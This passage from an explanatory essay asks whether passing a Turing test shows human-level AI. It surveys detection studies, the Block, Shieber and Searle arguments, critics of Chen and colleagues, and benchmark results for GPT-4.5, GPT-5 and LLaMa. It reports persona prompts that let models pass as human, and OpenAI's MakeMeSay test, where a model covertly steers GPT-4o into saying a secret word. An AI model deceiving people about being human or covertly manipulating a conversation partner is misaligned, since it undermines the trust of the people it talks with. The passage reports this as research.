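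Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, tried to isolate the stylistic part. They had GPT-5 compare the human and machine transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and list the traits that told them apart, then reduced the list to 16 traits and calculated how much each contributed. Brief, casual replies had nearly twice the weight of any other trait and pointed to a human witness. Small typos and uneven punctuation also pointed to a person. Slang, playful humour and natural follow-up questions pointed slightly towards a machine, perhaps because the persona prompt had asked for all three.

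Hasan and colleagues then trained seven open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), to score higher on these traits. The gains had no clear relation to size. When people chatted with two bots side by side, they more often found a model humanlike if it had this training. These results suggest that developers can train a model to seem more humanlike largely separately from improving its ability. They don't show that a small model could pass a Turing test, because the judges compared bots only with other bots, and most of the trained models still scored on the machine side of the scale.

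### Differences that judges miss

When judges can't tell a machine from a person, the two may write alike, or the judges may be missing a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Beyond pass or fail* to separate these possibilities. They used single written answers rather than conversations. The answers were to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, which test whether the reader understands what a character is thinking. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the machine by its poor reasoning. They paired each machine answer with a human one and showed each pair to people and to GPT models acting as judges.

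About 1,900 people each judged one pair of answers, one from a human and one from GPT-4, and about 1,900 more did the same with GPT-5. Half the judges had to pick the human's answer and half the machine's, which is logically the same task. Accuracy is given as a sensitivity score, where 0 means guessing and 1.36 means about three right answers in four.

| Judges and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
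|---|---|---|
| People, picking the machine's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, picking the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT model of the same generation, picking the machine's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| GPT model of the same generation, picking the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 harder to detect, and did especially badly when they had to pick the human, as judges do in a standard Turing test. GPT-4's score was negative because it usually picked its own answers as the human ones.

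The machines' answers still differed from people's, though. Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer, including length, typos, punctuation and redundancy, and fitted a statistical model to predict from these which answer was the machine's. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, while GPT-5's were about the same length but had denser punctuation and fewer typos.

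A second set of models predicted the judges' choices from the same features, to show which ones the judges relied on. When judging GPT-4's answers, people relied mainly on length, which was a useful cue. When judging GPT-5's, they still gave length substantial weight although it no longer helped, and they made little use of punctuation and typos. Frequent chatbot users who had to pick the machine's answer did use these newer cues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most people were applying a rule of thumb learned from older models.

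They also compared the features people mentioned in their explanations with the features that predicted their choices. The two matched moderately well for GPT-4's answers, but no better than chance for GPT-5's. The reasons Jones and Bergen's judges gave are therefore an uncertain guide to what decided their verdicts.

Live conversation produces a similar gap. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into three-member online groups, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. After working on a task together, participants labelled each of their teammates as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human ones as AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Quick replies made them somewhat more likely to suspect a machine, but the measurable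 features of the conversation predicted their verdicts only weakly. A computer could use the same conversations to classify the speakers with high accuracy. Unlike judges in a Turing test, these people had no reason to look for a machine while they were chatting.

### Machines as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether machines can also detect what judges missed in a real Turing test. It uses 557 games from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, after excluding those with very short conversations. AI judges were given both transcripts from each game and had to say which witness was human. The original human judges had been right in 54.6% of these games.

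GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, got 89.4% right when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Among general-purpose language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 77.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Older models, including GPT-4 at 48.3%, did no better than guessing. So some machines detect what people miss, but the language models' accuracy depends heavily on the persona.

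| Judge | Machine witness without the persona | Machine witness with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |

The persona lowered each language model's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. They still did slightly better than chance against it, while the human judges did worse. GPTZero's accuracy was about the same with and without the persona. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and rules about slang and apostrophes apparently don't remove that predictability. Because ELIZA doesn't use a language model, this method worked less well against it. GPTZero was right in only 59% of ELIZA's games, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right in all of them.

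Hager and colleagues point out that their best judges are newer than the witnesses and may have seen text from them in training. They also tested only one persona. The AI judges could study finished transcripts without time pressure, while the human judges had to run two chats under a time limit. However, people who read transcripts of the 2023 games did worse than the live judges. The benchmark shows that the winning models' messages still differed from people's in detectable ways, but not that a detector would catch a current model with a different persona.

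### What a pass is evidence of

Being detectable by GPTZero doesn't count against a model's intelligence, because a brilliant writer could have an equally recognisable statistical signature. For the same reason, a pass is weak evidence of intelligence if the judges merely missed the signature. The strength of the evidence depends on which abilities the model had to use to pass.

To win, the model had to follow a conversation that could go anywhere, stay in character and give replies that made sense. ELIZA, which couldn't do this, had a low win rate. But 88% of the games contained no question about knowledge or reasoning, so most wins don't show whether the model could have answered one. Even in the other 12%, the persona makes a win weaker evidence, because a bored teenager who replies "idk" to a maths problem is believable, and judges tend to treat ignorance as a sign of humanity. A model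 might give that reply and win whether or not it could solve the problem.

Jones and Bergen recommend treating the test as one kind of evidence among others, useful because people question the system freely instead of scoring it on a fixed set of problems. That advantage depends on what people choose to ask. Judges who spent their five minutes on hard problems and counted evasive answers against a witness would learn more about its intelligence, but they would sometimes reject real people who couldn't do the problems.

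## Does passing show that a machine has human-level intelligence?

Turing argued for crediting a successful machine with thought by comparing it to how we treat other people. He was replying to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. Nobody can feel another person's thoughts either, so anyone who applied the standard to people would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. We avoid this, Turing wrote, with "the polite convention that everyone thinks." We apply the convention to people because of how they behave, so a machine that behaves equally well has the same claim to it.

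Turing had a demanding conversation in mind. In his example, a judge questions the writer of a sonnet that opens "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The judge suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep up answers like these. A judge learns much less by asking what somebody did at the weekend.

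Getting from a pass to human-level AI takes three steps:

1. A machine that passes can respond sensibly to whatever a judge might type.
2. Anything that can do that is intelligent, in the sense that it thinks.
3. Anything that thinks in this sense has human-level ability.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber set out the first two steps in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), and those are the ones philosophers have argued over. Treating the test as a milestone for AGI also requires the third step, which is the weakest. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block noted that "intelligent" in this debate means having thought or reason, not being more intelligent than someone else. A six-year-old thinks but can't do an accountant's job. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that Turing's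 paper asks whether machines can think and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

A more demanding test could give better evidence of human-level intelligence, because the judge may ask about anything. If tax experts couldn't tell a machine from an accountant after hours of questions about tax, the machine would have shown much of what accountants know. Passing as human in a short conversation about hobbies would show far less.

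### Evidence that accumulates

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks gave the modern version of Turing's argument in their *Nature* comment. (This is Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say we infer that other people understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They want the same rule for machines.

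The argument from performance to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a colleague translates a letter, repairs a spreadsheet and explains a joke, general intelligence explains all of it better than a separate trick for each task. Chen and colleagues reason in the same way about language models that hold conversations, win olympiad medals and solve doctoral-level problems. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for these models.

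Chen and colleagues believe that human-level AI has arrived, but they base their case on a range of evidence, and a Turing test contributes only a small part of it. They write that "no single test is definitive" and that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. "Turing-test level" is the lowest of their three tiers, and a few minutes of small talk can't show the depth that their definition demands. They deny that a pocket calculator has general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, and the same reasoning would exclude a program that could chat like a person but do nothing else. So even on their view, passing a Turing test isn't sufficient for human-level AI.

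### A machine that looks up its answers

Block argued that sensible conversation does not prove intelligence. He first strengthened the view he was attacking. Because a judge may be too easily fooled or too suspicious, he left the judge out and considered a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. The definition requires only the capacity, because an intelligent being might be paralysed or might prefer to look stupid. He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

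Block imagined a machine that stores every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A large team of programmers would list the conversations, and to keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and repeats the process. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its replies is the programmers' own.

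Block compared the lookup machine to a man called Jones, who seems to be a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but who is only copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Once we know his method, his games are no longer evidence of his ability. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He denied that this would mean every programmed machine shows only its makers' intelligence. A machine that learned and solved problems for itself would have its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents raised them. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

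Some philosophers reject Block's example. Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour is that a machine stocked with an hour of replies has nothing to print in the sixty-first minute. Block answered that the programmers could in principle stock it for a test of any given length.

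The phrase "in principle" conceals an enormous table. It needs a stored reply for every series of messages the judge might have typed so far. Suppose that in a five-minute chat the judge types for half the time, at 40 words a minute. That makes 100 words, or about 600 characters with spaces. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, by a common estimate, so the number of plausible texts of that length is about:

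2⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store around 10¹⁰⁰ replies. If the judge typed only 25 words, the table would need about 10⁴⁵ entries, still far more than the 10²³ or so bytes that all the world's computers might hold. The estimate also leaves out judges who type random keystrokes, a strategy that worked well against GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

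### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepted that Block's machine is conceivable and that a pass therefore can't logically guarantee intelligence. He argued that a pass can still prove intelligence statistically, using the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In an interactive proof, a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions that a bluffer would probably get wrong. Each good answer makes a bluff less likely, though no number of them makes the claim certain.

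Suppose a machine has sensible replies for only 90% of the conversations that judges might start. Its chance of getting through 100 independently chosen conversations is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. So if a machine does get through all 100, we can be confident that it can handle nearly all such conversations, including those nobody has tried. Repeated testing also rules out luck, because a machine that hits keys at random might produce one perfect conversation but would not keep doing so.

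No physical object could store replies to every conversation, so a machine that can cope with almost any conversation must be producing replies that nobody stored. Block had suggested repairing the definition of intelligence by excluding an "exponential explosion of search". Shieber preferred to exclude exponential storage, because the machine's reliance on memory is what conflicts with our intuitions. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he tightened the physical limit by including the time needed to communicate across a large store. According to his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

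Today's models aren't Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which is too few to hold his table of conversations. A model that stored some replies and improvised the rest wouldn't be a true lookup program either. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, makes it a ground rule that the table must be exhaustive and not rest on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks."

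Shieber's reply does not show that a machine which passes is intelligent, for two reasons. He acknowledged the first himself, writing that he had refuted only Block's argument and that another might succeed. The second is that even if a machine cannot pass from memory alone, it could produce new replies in many ways, some of which may fall well short of thought. Critics of language models, for example, say the models merely recombine patterns from their training text.

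One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* claimed that the models only interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but added that most of what people do, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply outside toy cases, because a language model's inputs can vary in so many ways that nearly every new one lies outside the range of the old ones.

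The other gap is in how judges sample questions. An interactive proof works because the questioner draws on the full range of questions. If judges mostly ask about jobs and hobbies, as they did in San Diego, repeated passes are strong evidence that the machine can talk about jobs and hobbies, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a question about tax law.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in comments on Daily Nous that the size of Block's table is beside the point. He takes the example to make a conceptual point, that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, which leaves open how large the system has to be. He added that language models prove it need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. Maudlin is right that a conceivable counterexample is enough to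 show that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But somebody asking what to conclude when a real machine passes can ignore machines that nobody could build.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle offered a different counterexample in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese.

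Shieber thought Searle's argument was "too woolly to argue against" and rested on the article of faith that nothing that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Edward Feser applies Searle's argument to language models. He argues that algorithms respond to the physical form of words and never to their meaning. Since the word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, an algorithm that tracks only the word can imitate someone who has the concept. In his view, more data would improve the imitation without adding any grasp of meaning.

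Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding more than ability. As Searle describes it, the room's replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI concerns only what a system can do, so if such a room could also do a lawyer's work as well as the best lawyers at a competitive price, it would meet that part of the definition. Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a machine that passes a Turing test to do badly at any task.

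Shieber's comparison between a cold and fluency in Italian helps explain why the two sides talk past each other. A boy can fake a cold, because being ill takes more than coughing and staying in bed. But if someone chats with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say that he is only faking fluency. People who define human-level AI by what a system can do treat it like fluency. Searle and Feser treat intelligence like illness, as something that underlies the symptoms. On their view, no Turing test could be enough to show it, however long or difficult, and neither could any of Chen and colleagues' tiers.

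### Judges who are easily fooled

Gullible judges are a reason to doubt that passing shows a machine can converse sensibly, a step that Block's and Searle's examples don't challenge. Block raised this worry too, before he removed the judge from the definition. He recalled that Weizenbaum's secretary asked her boss to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA privately. How easily we are fooled depends on how suspicious we are and how much we know about machines, so Block thought it silly to tie the nature of intelligence to human judgement. He also worried that a chauvinistic judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style.

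The philosopher Keith Gunderson made a related point in 1964 with a parody. A judge puts a foot through a hole in a wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the judge has to say whether it was a man or a woman. Because the game reveals so little, a mechanism that drops rocks might confuse the judge as well as a person does, but nobody would conclude that rocks can do what people do when they step on toes. In 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that AI researchers should stop treating the Turing test as a goal, partly because it depends on its judges.

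In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to Chen and colleagues that the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. But Eugene Goostman only met a 30% threshold. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, and the same judges picked ELIZA only 23% of the time, so simple credulity can't explain GPT-4.5's score.

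Experimenters can do more about gullible judges than about lookup tables or Chinese rooms. They can recruit suspicious judges, pay them for correct verdicts and tell them which questions tend to expose machines. None of this would lead Searle to credit his room with understanding, but it does make a pass better evidence of conversational ability. The San Diego judges chose their own questions, and few of them asked about knowledge or reasoning.

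### What the critics of the *Nature* article attack

In published replies to Chen and colleagues, some critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence, others reject the paper's definition of intelligence, and a few reject both. A Turing test measures behaviour, so if the inference fails, a pass shows little about intelligence under any definition that goes beyond ability. A pass may still be good evidence of something narrower if only the definition is wrong.

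In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues against inferring human-level intelligence from a passed Turing test. He says Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. We have no alternative explanation for people's cognitive behaviour, he writes, but we do know how language models work: statistical optimisation makes them good at predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do without adding understanding, and that establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

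No computer could meet Vannacci's condition, because the operation of any computer fully accounts for its output, however intelligent it is. The condition would therefore rule out AGI in principle, which he says he doesn't intend. Knowing that training rewarded good prediction also doesn't explain how a model finds a proof, any more than knowing that evolution rewarded reproduction explains how a mathematician does. In Johnson's account of the article, Leon Bergen says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. He and Vannacci are talking about different things, since engineers know the training objective and every arithmetical step but can't yet say in general what method a model uses to solve a problem.

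Maudlin gives a better version of the same objection. We can usually tell that a fruit grew on a tree by glancing at it in a shop. If we learned that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, knowing that a speaker is human, with a normal brain and no phone, is evidence about whether their good answers come from intelligence. Knowing that engineers built language models from human writing is relevant too. Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric bias to demand more of machines than of people. Maudlin replies that it is ordinary reasoning from all the available evidence, and he is right about this. His argument shows that the same conversation is weaker evidence of thought when it comes from a machine. He goes further and says he would never accept output alone as proof, which follows from Block's example but not from the imitation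 fruit.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a shorter response in *Nature*, dispute both the inference from passing to human-level intelligence and the definition. They challenge the inference with a classic experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs. The pigeons' success doesn't show that they could reason about people more broadly. The paper also describes a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same final ratings as people but relied on different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

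These examples count against narrow tests more than against behavioural evidence in general. The researchers discovered the differences by observing more behaviour, such as how confident a rater was when there was little evidence. A pigeon would also fail a task that required it to know what a person is. So the examples support the view that matching people on one task, or in one sort of conversation, isn't enough to show human-level intelligence, and Chen and colleagues accept this.

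Critics say that Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence is too weak. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that broad success on benchmarks is a weaker standard. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals and pursue them adaptively. He thought Chen and colleagues had been hasty in answering such demands by comparing a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it only answered when asked.

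Daniel Story, another commenter, objected that they first define general intelligence as doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismiss a demand for human motor skills as anthropocentric. If Story is right that motor control is a cognitive ability, their definition includes some of the skills they want to leave out.

Feser objects that the definition is circular and too broad. He considers it circular because it explains intelligence through "cognitive" tasks, and a cognitive task is normally one that requires intelligence. He considers it too broad because it doesn't distinguish real intelligence from a simulation, just as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" would include pyrite. He prefers to define intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. The circularity does little harm in practice,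 because Chen and colleagues could list the tasks. The simulation objection is stronger against a claim that the machine thinks than against a claim about what it can do.

Feser compares AI to stage magic, which by design produces only the appearance of magic, however good the show. A magician who seems to saw a woman in half hasn't done so. But a machine that writes down a valid proof of a theorem has produced an actual proof, even if it only simulated proving the theorem.

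The philosopher P. D. Magnus objected to the question itself in *Turing cycles* (2026). He calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), without replying to the article. They reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single line along which machines approach and then pass us. They argue that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

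A machine could pass a Turing test because it converses well and still lack abilities that almost every good human conversationalist has. This is a serious problem for treating the test as a milestone for human-level intelligence. An adult who converses well can usually also plan a trip, remember last week's instructions and learn a new card game. We rely on this pattern when we infer general competence from a chat, but a machine's abilities may not follow it.

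### A guarantee or a piece of evidence

Passing a Turing test doesn't guarantee human-level AI. If we count every conceivable machine, Block's table is a counterexample. If we count only machines that someone could build, Shieber's argument rules out the table, but a real test still has a limited number of judges asking a limited number of questions. A machine that handled those questions would pass even if it failed at much else. Chen and colleagues don't claim a guarantee either.

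The weaker claim, that a pass is evidence of human-level AI, still holds. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems without human-level ability would pass the same test. Suppose an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of having human-level ability before it takes a test, and thinks a system with that ability would pass 90% of the time. The table shows the probability of human-level ability she should assign after a pass, using Bayes' rule.

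| Chance that a system without human-level ability passes | Probability of human-level ability after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) = 91% |
| 10% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% |
| 50% | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) = 17% |

In 1950, or even 2010, it was reasonable to put the chance in the left-hand column very low, because nobody knew how to build a program that conversed well but lacked most other human abilities. Persona prompts and training on huge amounts of human writing have raised that chance, at least for short tests with casual judges, so the same pass should persuade us less than it would have persuaded Turing. This is Maudlin's point about imitation fruit in numerical form, and it holds whatever one thinks about machine understanding.

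A pass is also less informative when better evidence is available. If we want to know whether a system can do an accountant's work, we can test it on accounting tasks. Someone who already knows the results would learn little from hearing that strangers took the system for a person in a five-minute chat. The test was most informative when conversation was the only broad ability anyone could examine in a machine, which is no longer true of language models.

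## How far did the models that passed fall short of human ability?

Three language models have passed a controlled three-party test: LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Block had to imagine a machine that conversed well without being intelligent, but these models exist, and researchers have measured how they do on tasks that people can do. If any of them lacked an ability that human-level AI requires, then passing that test doesn't entail human-level AI, even among machines that have been built.

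### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one in two. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, rather than how long the model works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

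GPT-4.5 had a horizon of about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, after METR expanded its set of tasks. Such a large change means the estimate is only a rough guide, but both GPT-5 figures are far below the week a professional might spend on a project.

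OpenAI also tested GPT-4.5 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real payments attached. The model completed 20% of the coding jobs. On tasks that involved choosing the best of several proposed solutions, it was right 44% of the time, though some of those answers could have been lucky guesses. In total, it earned $186,125 out of a possible $500,800. OpenAI also gave it 12 attempts at each of more than 100 computer security challenges. It solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level.

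GPT-4.5 did better on short exercises, solving 79% of the coding problems that OpenAI took from its own interviews for research engineers. OpenAI warned against reading much into this score, because interview questions take about an hour and real research projects take from a month to more than a year.

One of OpenAI's tests, MakeMeSay, was closer to the skill needed to pass a Turing test. In it, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without raising suspicion. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time, while deep research, an OpenAI system designed for long research tasks, succeeded 24% of the time. On the freelance coding jobs, deep research did better, with about 46% to GPT-4.5's 20%. The model that was better at steering a conversation was therefore worse at engineering, although fooling GPT-4o isn't the same as fooling a person.

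### Puzzles that ordinary people can solve

Most people couldn't solve professional security challenges either, so failing them doesn't show that a machine falls short of an ordinary person. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require no language or specialist knowledge, makes a fairer comparison. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

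Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, who spent a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt. Occupation, mathematical background and programming skill had no clear relation to how well they did. In the final set, at least two people had solved each puzzle, and people got 66% of the grids they attempted right. Published human scores on ARC-AGI-2 differ because some sources give 100%, meaning that somebody solved each puzzle, while eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives an average of 60%, a better estimate of what one person can do.

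eWeek reported a score of 0% for GPT-4.5. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the benchmark, reported the same score for "pure" language models in general, meaning those that answer without first working through the problem at length. LLaMa is a model of this kind and presumably did no better. GPT-5, which does reason before it answers, scored 9.9% at its high setting, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so GPT-5 had solved some puzzles properly, but only about a sixth as many as an average person.

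ARC-AGI-2 exaggerates the overall gap between these models and people because its designers wanted puzzles that were "easy for humans, hard for AI". GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1, although teams using brute-force search had solved nearly half of its hidden puzzles by 2020.

### Paid remote work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could do whole freelance projects. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D animations, building designs, video games and data analysis. Half had taken at least 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

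GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects (about four), worth $1,180 out of a possible $143,991. The best of the six agents, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Most of the successes were in audio, images, writing and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents being unable to check and fix their own work, especially when this meant looking at a building or playing a game.

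They also ran GPT-5 in two ways, once giving it a command line and once letting it operate a computer as a person would. It completed about four projects the first way and about two, or 0.8%, the second way. A difference of two projects is too small to show that the method mattered, but the result gives no sign that GPT-5 could use a computer as well as an office worker. LLaMa-3.1-405B couldn't have operated a computer this way because it takes only text and can't see a screen.

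### The models as counterexamples

These results support an argument against the entailment:

1. GPT-5 passed a fifteen-minute three-party test.
2. GPT-5 couldn't complete most of the freelance projects that professionals complete on a computer.
3. A human-level AI could complete most of them.
4. So a machine can pass that test without being a human-level AI.

The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. The same argument works with GPT-4.5 and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or with any other model that passed while lacking a required ability. A better model in 2026 doesn't undo a counterexample, because it doesn't change what GPT-5 lacked when it passed. The argument applies only to the short tests these models took.

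The third statement can be challenged because no single person could do all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Few animators can also design buildings and mix audio. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their standard combines many human specialisations, unlike one based on a single well-educated person. If human-level AI means matching one person, GPT-5's score is weaker evidence of a shortfall than it seems, because a typical freelancer might also complete only a small share of the 240 projects.

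If the standard is what an individual person can do, the puzzles matter more, because ordinary people solve most of them in a few minutes. Chen and colleagues could answer that no particular ability is necessary for general intelligence. A blind person can't solve puzzles made of coloured grids but is no less intelligent for it, and the same reasoning might excuse LLaMa's inability to see a screen. This is a good reply to an argument based on one missing ability, but it is less convincing for GPT-4.5, which failed the puzzles, most of the freelance coding jobs and nearly all the professional security challenges. Someone who excuses each failure separately still has to explain what breadth of ability means if a model can have it while lacking all of these abilities.

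Defenders can also challenge the second statement by arguing that poor tools held the models back. Language models do practical work through a "scaffold" or "harness", software that lets them run commands, open files and keep notes. With a poor one, a model may perform below its ability. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 and used a scaffold it had tuned for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI called its own results a lower bound because better prompting or tools might improve them.

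Testers still have to choose between harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The same model could score differently under the two.

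GPT-4.5 needed its persona prompt to pass the Turing test. If we credit a model with being able to pass because it does so under the best instructions anyone has found, we should also judge its other abilities with the best tools anyone has found. By that standard the shortfall was still large. The best agent in the Remote Labor Index failed 97.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed between two and four, depending on its scaffold. Anyone who still holds that passing the test entails human-level ability would have to believe that tools nobody had built in 2025 would have let GPT-5 complete most of the projects.

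### Which definitions the models met

The table compares the three models with one definition from each family, and lists the two lower tiers of Chen and colleagues' definition separately.

| Definition | LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tests: Kurzweil's rules, with two-hour interviews | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Occupations: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical job | No; it handles only text | No; 20% of freelance coding jobs | No; 1.7% of freelance projects |
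| Breadth and depth, lowest tier: literacy and adequate conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breadth and depth, second tier: expert performance in several fields | Probably not | Doubtful | Arguably |

None of the models comes close to meeting the occupational definition, so under that definition any of them is a counterexample to the claim that passing a Turing test shows human-level AI. Under Kurzweil's rules only his own much longer test counts, and none of these models has taken it. A definition that required only a five-minute pass would count all three as human-level AI, regardless of their other abilities.

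The last row is a matter of judgement, because Chen and colleagues set no pass mark. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than the company's reasoning models on most of the tests in the system card. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and closer to the systems Chen and colleagues had in mind. Someone who thinks GPT-5 reached the second tier can deny that it is a counterexample. But to defend the entailment, they would have to say that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that tier too, which is much harder to believe.

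### What has changed by late 2026

Newer models have closed some of these gaps and narrowed others. The table compares their scores with those of the models that passed.

| Measure | Models that passed | Newer systems in 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | GPT-4.5: about 30 minutes; GPT-5: 2 to 4 hours | At least 16 hours (May) | Experts set the scale |
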